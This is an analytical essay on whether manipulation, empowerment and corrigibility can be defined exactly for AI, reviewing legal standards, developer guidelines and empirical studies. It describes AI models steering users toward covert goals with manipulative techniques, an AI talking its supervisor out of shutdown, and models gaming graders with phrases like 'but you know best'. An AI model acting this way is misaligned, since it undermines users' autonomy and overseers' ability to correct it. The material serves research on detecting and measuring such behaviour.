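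Byrnes tried it out on a man who wants to look nice tonight and has ten minutes to dry a wool sweater. The hottest dryer setting would dry it in time but ruin it. Byrnes asks why the part of the man's mind that is drying the sweater doesn't delete the wish to look nice. He answers that the mind does not have separate parts in this sense. It is more like someone looking at a large painting, who can focus on only one patch at a time but interprets it in light of the rest. The wish to look nice stays at the back of the man's mind, and it is the only thing he really cares about, so he resolves any conflict in its favor. For AI, this suggests only that a system should keep its supervisor's wishes in mind in the same way and drop any idea that would bother the supervisor. Byrnes believes that many people already treat this as the obvious plan.

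Wentworth replied that the drying part has no reason to delete the other wish and would instead draw attention away from it, as happens when people become so absorbed in a task that they forget what it was for. Byrnes granted this but thought people usually notice their mistake later and learn from it.

One of the other commenters argued from recordings of brain activity that people mostly turn the whole mind to one subgoal at a time, so there are few separate parts to overwrite. Another replied that the puzzle remains, because a person who needs to buy food may set a reminder to control her later behaviour, but does not consider making herself sick so that she will be hungrier and buy more. A third suggested giving each part a restricted version of its problem, so that a part planning a trip to the shop could choose "turn left at the light" but not "brainwash the rest of the mind".

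The most useful suggestion for a definition began with one part of the system discovering a trick for overwriting the others. That part might first protect itself and its copies against the trick. As more tricks stopped working, attempts at influence would come to look like ordinary argument, with evidence, rival explanations and open disagreement. A sensible reasoner would stay open to these because she learns from them. Counsel could therefore be defined as influence that a reasoner would stay open to even if she could block any influence she chose. This test resembles Demski's standard and has the same weakness in the case of the man about to join a cult.

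Even if Wentworth is right about the parts of a mind, people and AIs differ from those parts because they don't necessarily share one overall goal. Among the parts, overwriting is harmful because it sets back their shared goal. In *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing Than Terminal Goals* (2025), Wentworth and David Lorell give the example of chefs who all want their restaurant to succeed. Each has good reason to leave the others enough room and equipment, even without a special rule, but may be willing to make trouble for a taxi driver in another city. Wentworth and Lorell see some hope that the same reasoning extends beyond a shared goal, because many different goals require similar steps.

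The argument therefore supports an exact concept of corrigibility better than an exact concept of manipulation. An AI working for a supervisor is like a part with an assigned task, and the rule "do not change the goal of whoever gave you the task" might have an exact form. That rule would cover the AI that talks its supervisor out of shutting it down. It would help much less with the case of a woman deciding how much she cares about animals, because she is not carrying out anyone's task and her overall goal is itself in question.

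### Which of the four outcomes fits each concept

The concept of agency splits into parts, much as the concept of heat did. One part is the dependence of events on a person's wants through her own decisions. This can be defined exactly once a frame is chosen, and a better model of people makes it easier to measure. Another part, the idea of a will without causes, has been abandoned, as vital force was. The last part is the condition that she came to have her wants in an acceptable way, which nobody has defined exactly.

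Empowerment is also best split into two quantities, the number of results a person can reliably bring about and the number of her possible goals that she can achieve. Both can still be defined when the model of the person is accurate. An AI that is certain Anna will press a switch can still calculate that the light will come on if she does and stay off if she doesn't, so the switch gives her one bit of empowerment. Neither quantity depends on what the person actually wants, although that is part of what people mean by power over their own lives.

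Manipulation divides less neatly. Deception is close to a concept that researchers can keep with corrections, provided an AI with a new model of the brain can still identify beliefs and intentions in that model. Influence on what people want can be defined only relative to a baseline, if at all. If no baseline is generally accepted, the distinction between counsel and manipulation may disappear, as the one between natural and artificial motion did, and researchers would study influence without it. The failures so far make this fairly likely but don't prove it, since people also went a long time without a good definition of temperature.

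The physical precedents are an imperfect guide because words like "hot" don't express approval or disapproval. "Manipulation" expresses disapproval, so a definition that changes which acts it covers also changes which acts people condemn, and accuracy alone can't justify that. Byrnes asks why he should go on wanting an AI not to manipulate people if the idea is confused, a kind of question physicists didn't have to ask about impetus. He jokes that "we humans are not sufficiently good at philosophy to go insane." He expects his answer to leave ordinary life much as it was, but has left it for a later post.

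Physicists could also improve on touch as a measure of temperature because they found instruments that didn't depend on it. A thermometer gives the same reading whoever holds it and whatever they hope to see. For manipulation, the only instrument so far is human judgement, including that of the person who may have been manipulated. An AI that shifts what a whole society finds acceptable also shifts the judgements people would use to detect the manipulation, as if heating water moved the marks on every thermometer. Epistemic iteration could still work for deception, where an experimenter can compare what someone believes with the facts, but it is hard to see what she would compare someone's wants with.

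The deepest difference is that water has a temperature before anyone measures it, while a person may have no settled view about the suffering of pigs, or about what to do with her life, until she has talked and thought about it. The view she reaches can also depend on whom she talks to first, whereas water would reach the same temperature if the heat had arrived in a different order. In such a case, a perfect model of her brain would show what she would come to want after each possible conversation, but it would not show that one of those was what she had wanted all along.

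## Working with the concepts when no exact definition is available

Companies and regulators can't wait for an exact definition of manipulation, because they have to decide now what an AI may say to people. They write a standard in ordinary language, measure something that usually accompanies manipulation, or ask people to judge individual cases. None of these methods needs an exact definition, but anyone who relies on them should know which parts of the everyday concept each method keeps and how to notice when it stops working.

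### Written standards

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) is a long document in plain English that Anthropic uses to train its Claude models. It describes the values and behaviour the company intends Claude to have. To avoid manipulation, Claude should not exploit people's psychological weaknesses or bypass their rational agency, and should appeal to emotion or self-interest only where the appeal is accurate and relevant. The constitution adds, as a rough test, that something has probably gone wrong if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone.

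OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec. Its 2025 versions forbid the assistant from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda, whether by concealing relevant facts or selectively emphasising viewpoints.

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans a system only if it meets all of these conditions. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The techniques must be intended to distort a person's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The person must then make a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause "significant harm" or be reasonably likely to. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines distinguish this from lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims and gives people accurate information.

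Each text keeps different elements of the everyday concept. Claude's constitution and the Act both address bypassed or impaired reason, while the Model Spec addresses whose aims the conversation serves. Only the Act requires harm. It is also the only one with a baseline, which is what the person would otherwise have decided, but it doesn't specify what "otherwise" means.

These differences affect the verdicts. Suppose an AI, like James, used good arguments to talk Jacques out of his faith for its own benefit. The Model Spec forbids this because the AI has its own agenda, and the disclosure test in Claude's constitution would probably rule it out too. The Act might not, because Jacques understood the arguments and could still make an informed decision, even though it led to his death. Now suppose an AI, like Michael, got Rachel to take a degree that would be good for her by using her compulsion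 to do the opposite of whatever it does. This breaks the constitution's rule against exploiting psychological weaknesses, but the Act allows it because it does no significant harm.

None of the three meets the requirement that two people who apply a definition to the same facts get the same answer. People can disagree about what is a weakness, whose agenda an AI is pursuing, or when an impairment is appreciable. For Claude, this is partly deliberate. Anthropic grants that specific rules are more predictable, transparent and testable, and keeps a few "hard constraints" for especially dangerous behaviour. Otherwise it prefers broad principles, because a model that follows rules mechanically may apply them badly in situations nobody foresaw. This is a sensible response to open texture, but it leaves unclear cases to whoever interprets the text, which in most conversations is the AI itself. Lawmakers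 have less freedom to do this, since a company needs to know in advance what it can be fined for, and that may be one reason why the Act covers so much less.

### Counting techniques and changed minds

Testing whether a model meets such a standard requires measuring what it does. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, researchers at Google DeepMind distinguish harm in the process from harm in the outcome. Trying to bypass someone's reason wrongs them even if the attempt fails, and a successful attempt may also leave them worse off. The researchers did not adopt the Act's threshold of significant harm, partly because experimenters can't ethically inflict such harm and partly because small harms to many people can add up. Developers can also observe what a model says before its release, but not the effects it will have afterward.

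The researchers ran nine experiments with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Each participant gave an opinion, on a scale from 0 to 100, about a public policy, two investment funds or two food supplements. Some then read a set of cards that favoured one side. The others exchanged at least five messages with the model Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal, such as turning them against the use of live facial recognition by the police. In one version of these conversations, the researchers told the model not to deceive anyone or invent facts. In the other, they told it to use particular manipulative techniques. Afterwards participants gave their opinion again and could act on it, for example by signing a petition or donating part of their payment. The charities, funds and supplements were fictitious, as participants learned at the end.

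The table shows the percentage of people who changed sides, among those who began on the opposite side from the cards or the AI. The percentages are calculated from the published counts.

| Subject | Read the cards | Talked to an AI with a covert goal | Talked to an AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

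To measure the process, the researchers chose eight techniques with the help of outside experts: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning a group of people, casting doubt on what others say, casting doubt on the person's own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency. Another language model checked every reply in the policy experiments. It detected at least one technique in 30.3 per cent of replies when the AI had instructions to use them, and in 8.8 per cent when it had only a goal.

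The AI that was told to manipulate used these techniques more than three times as often, but on policy it changed hardly more minds, and the three-point difference could easily be chance. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change of opinion, while maligning a group and casting doubt on other sources were correlated with more. These are only correlations, and the researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons they made. Two tests for the same concept disagree here, which is the kind of symptom that interested McCarthy. The researchers conclude that how often an AI manipulates and how well it succeeds have to be measured separately, much as heat and temperature do.

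Even the count of techniques depends on how manipulation is defined. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* uses the word to mean covertly steering someone towards a hidden objective. Under that definition, the AI was trying to manipulate everyone it talked to in both versions, because it had a covert goal in both. An AI that argued as James did might use none of the eight techniques and so score zero.

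The figures for changed minds have the opposite fault of including too much. The researchers call this measure "persuasive efficacy" because a person may have changed her opinion in response to honest arguments. In finance, where the effect was largest, they suggest that talking to the AI may have helped people understand the details better than the cards did. The AI also argued for the risky fund with some people and for the safe fund with others. If it persuaded a cautious saver to move her money out of the risky fund, it may have given her good advice, but she counts in the table the same as someone it led into a mistake.

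Studies that measure only persuasion can't separate the two either. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* reviews large experiments from 2025 in which Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI models persuaded people mainly by giving them many facts, and much less by tailoring messages to them. Hause Lin and colleagues also found that AI models changed voters' minds by presenting relevant facts and evidence. Persuading people this way sounds like counsel, but Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make their claims less accurate. A persuasion score doesn't show whether the claims were true or fairly chosen.

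The cards about supplements looked like reviews by other users, and they changed more minds than the cards on other subjects. That may be part of why the AI, which was compared with the cards, seemed weak on health. Here too, the measured influence depends on the baseline, in this case a set of cards written for the experiment.

### How far the raters agreed

The language-model judge that looked for the eight techniques was correct 94.8 per cent of the time on clear examples, for which at least two outside experts had supplied the right answers. Its accuracy fell to 57.3 per cent on harder cases, which were replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. For these, its verdicts were compared with those of two people who followed written definitions and examples.

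Experts also labelled a small number of the hard cases. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The experts' agreement was 0.15 with the language model and −0.046 with ordinary people. The researchers take this as a sign that the model has learned a more stable version of the concept than laypeople use. That interpretation seems generous, because social scientists usually want an alpha of at least 0.67 before they draw even tentative conclusions. The results mostly show that the experts agreed little with either the model or ordinary people. The sample was small, and any set of borderline cases will produce low agreement. But people need a definition most for borderline cases, because they can recognise the clear ones without it.

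This matters even more when developers train an AI to avoid whatever the judge flags. The AI will stop producing the clear cases, and most of the cases that remain will be ones on which experts and laypeople disagree.

### Disempowerment in real conversations

Experiments with invented supplements can't show what happens when people bring their own problems to an AI. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for disempowerment in about 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude in one week of December 2025. It defines someone as situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. This depends little on how many options she has, which is what the formal measure of empowerment counts, so a millionaire with many options can still be disempowered.

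They give the example of someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI might lead her to believe that the forest is only scrubland. It might pressure her into believing that economic needs always come before the environment. Or she might be short of time and ask it to write her public comment, which then fails to express what she thinks. In all three cases, she could be as free to act as before.

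This definition includes what the formal measures leave out, but it depends on the word "authentic", which is as hard to define as "manipulation". A person's values also can't be seen in a transcript. Sharma and colleagues therefore mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. They compare this to a patient's position with her doctor, who could mislead her, whether or not he does, because he controls both her treatment and much of what she knows about it.

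One Claude model filtered out conversations that were clearly irrelevant, and a stronger one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each scale. Severe potential for distorted beliefs, as when the AI confirms someone's delusion that the government is pursuing her, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At a hundred million conversations a day, that would be 76,000. Severe potential for distorted value judgements or actions was rarer. The potential for at least one of these distortions was moderate or severe in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1 per cent of those about software.

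Some transcripts showed that the potential had become real. Sharma and colleagues found signs that people had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and signs that they had acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then came back to say things like "it wasn't me". That complaint is close to the everyday idea that an action should come from one's own will. The researchers found no such cases for value judgements. But their method depends on people recognising in the same conversation that something has gone wrong. It would therefore find few cases if such changes were rare, or if they were so thorough that people saw nothing wrong with their new values.

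To check the model's ratings, one person rated 50 conversations on seven scales, giving 350 ratings. The model matched the human rating exactly 74 per cent of the time and came within one step of it 96 per cent of the time. The second figure is less impressive than it looks because, with only four levels, a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one step whenever the right answer was none, mild or moderate. With only one human rater, the check also can't show whether two people would have agreed. Sharma and colleagues describe the results as a broad picture rather than precise estimates.

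### A benchmark for supporting agency

Benchmarks are cheaper because they don't need real users. HumanAgencyBench, which Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues published in 2025, tests how far an AI assistant supports human agency. It breaks the concept into six behaviors: asking clarifying questions, not manipulating the user's values, correcting misinformation, leaving important decisions to the user, encouraging learning, and maintaining social boundaries. Language models write the users' messages and grade the replies.

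The assistants gave low to moderate support overall, and those that did well on one habit did not always do well on the others. Anthropic's models scored best overall but worst on avoiding the manipulation of values. Anyone choosing by total score would therefore pick the models that do worst on the habit closest to the subject of this discussion. For a concept that seems to have several parts, six separate scores are more informative than their sum.

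Simulated users may also behave differently from real ones. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, the AI told to manipulate used at least one manipulative technique in 64.5 per cent of its replies to simulated participants, about twice the rate with real people. A benchmark of this kind can compare models, but it can't show how often people will encounter the behaviour or how it will affect them. It also rests on the assumption that more of each habit is better, but a nurse who asks an AI for a drug dose in an emergency doesn't want to be encouraged to work it out herself.

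### The case for human judgement

People deal with manipulation every day without a definition. They may be much better at recognising it than at explaining it, so one could rely on their judgement and give them better information. The AI would report any way it influences people that might be borderline, and a person would decide whether to allow it. For example, an AI that helps a woman choose an insurance plan might tell her that it listed the cheapest plan first, and that people tend to choose the first option. She could accept this or ask for a random order. Nobody would have to foresee every case, and the verdicts on earlier cases would guide later ones.

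This proposal has two advantages. Much manipulation works only because the victim doesn't know about it, and reports would expose it. Reports would also help with cases that no list of techniques covers. For example, James could hardly have told Jacques that he was presenting these arguments because he hoped to inherit. The disclosure test in Claude's constitution relies on a similar idea, but it requires only that Claude would be comfortable disclosing its influence, not that it always do so.

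*Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* discusses a related plan, in which AIs learn people's overall sense of which interactions are good and which are bad, and then interact only in the good ways. Byrnes regards this as giving up on a True Name and relying on human judgement instead. He expects people who work on language models to find the plan obvious, and he doesn't comment on whether it would work for those models. He worries about a different kind of AI, which has humanlike motives and also cares about the distant future.

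### Judgement that shifts

Byrnes fears that this AI, like the one that wanted paperclips, would gradually shift social norms towards its own goal. It might do this without intending to, and its reports would then be a poor defence, because it can't report a shift it hasn't noticed.

The person who reads the reports may not notice either, since she compares each case with what she has come to regard as normal. Suppose she accepts any influence up to 5 per cent stronger than last year's. After twenty years she will accept influence that is

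1.05²⁰ ≈ 2.65

times as strong as at the start, although she would have refused such a jump at any point along the way.

AIs already help set the standards. Claude's constitution lists several Claude models among its authors. There may be nothing wrong with that, and a model may well notice ambiguities that people miss. But if each generation of models helps write the rules for the next, a small bias could build up in the rules, and people who judged conversations by those rules would not see it.

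One precaution is to keep a set of old conversations and ask new raters about them every year. If raters in 2030 accept a sales talk that raters in 2026 called manipulative, the standard has changed. This doesn't show whether it changed for the worse, because people also change their standards for good reasons. Many societies once accepted cigarette advertising that they would now condemn. People would still have to decide whether they endorse the change, and by then they would be judging with the new norms.

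### Standards that an AI can satisfy too easily

An AI can also meet a person's standard in a way that defeats her reason for having it, which is another case of Goodhart's law. Sharma and colleagues found an example in their own grading. They wrote 360 conversations that were likely to draw a disempowering reply, generated 32 replies to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used another Claude model to judge which replies supported disempowerment. The grader sometimes judged replies with identical advice differently, only because one of them added a phrase such as "but you know best". An AI trained to score well with this grader could learn to add the phrase and go on making people's decisions for them.

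An AI can use the same trick with reports. If it reports 200 possible influences a day and its user has time to read ten, she misses 95 per cent of them even though the AI has disclosed them all. If it reports fewer, it has to choose which ones count as borderline, and that choice depends on the judgement that the reports were supposed to check.

User approval is also an unreliable guide. Sharma and colleagues studied more than half a million conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. The share of thumbs up was higher than average in conversations with at least moderate potential for disempowerment, and in those where users had apparently come to believe something false. It was much lower where users had acted against their values, often because they already regretted it. The ratings were optional and applied to whole conversations, so they don't prove that people like being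 misled. They do suggest that people notice a bad message once it has gone wrong, but not a false belief while they still hold it.

Developers often train AIs with a preference model, which learns to predict which replies people will prefer. Sharma and colleagues used such a model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, to choose among the 32 replies. The share of disempowering replies hardly changed. Training on people's preferences may therefore not make this problem much worse, but it doesn't solve it.

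One could try to avoid needing either definitions or judges by building an AI that is bad at manipulation, like a brilliant engineer with no social skills. Byrnes thinks it would be very hard to keep such an AI that way, because a competent one will eventually learn to understand people. It would also be a poor teacher, because it couldn't tell what was confusing a student.

Human judgement works better when the judge is not the person under influence, sees the conversation before knowing how it turned out, and has time to think. Relying on such judges is reasonable for today's assistants, whose mistakes people can often discover and correct. It is a much weaker safeguard against an AI that pursues a goal over many years, because the judges live in the society that the AI is changing. The choice of judges also matters, because experts and laypeople agree no better than chance on the hard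 cases.

### Signs that a working definition is failing

People who use an inexact definition can at least watch for signs of trouble, such as a fall in agreement between raters. Some decline is normal once an AI has stopped producing the obvious cases, so it is more useful to compare agreement on cases that seemed equally difficult when the definition was new. If two careful raters used to agree about appeals to guilt and no longer do, either the AI has found a form of appeal that the definition doesn't settle, or the raters have begun to mean different things by its terms.

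Another sign is that raters' verdicts depend on whether they approve of the result. Byrnes observes that people call influence "counsel" when it seems good and "manipulation" when it seems bad. This can be tested with messages from the DeepMind experiments, in which the AI argued for facial recognition with some participants and against it with others. Researchers could show raters equally frightening messages from both sides and ask for the raters' own opinions on facial recognition. If supporters find manipulation only in the messages against it, and opponents only in the messages for it, then verdicts under that definition reflect the raters' politics.

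It is also a bad sign if scores improve but complaints do not fall. Suppose a company halves the share of conversations that its classifier flags, but just as many users write that they regret sending a message the AI drafted for them. The AI has probably learned what triggers the classifier. Fewer complaints can also mislead, because they can mean that the AI has become better at keeping people content. Alice, whose assistant soothed her worries until she went back to fast food, would not have complained, but she had said what she wanted before the assistant changed her mind. It would help to ask people beforehand what they want from an AI and compare this with what they got.

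Evaluators can also check whether a superficial change, such as adding "but you know best" to a reply or deleting it, reverses the grader's verdict. If it does, the company should correct the grader before training anything on it, because an AI trained against the grader will find such phrases sooner than the evaluators do.
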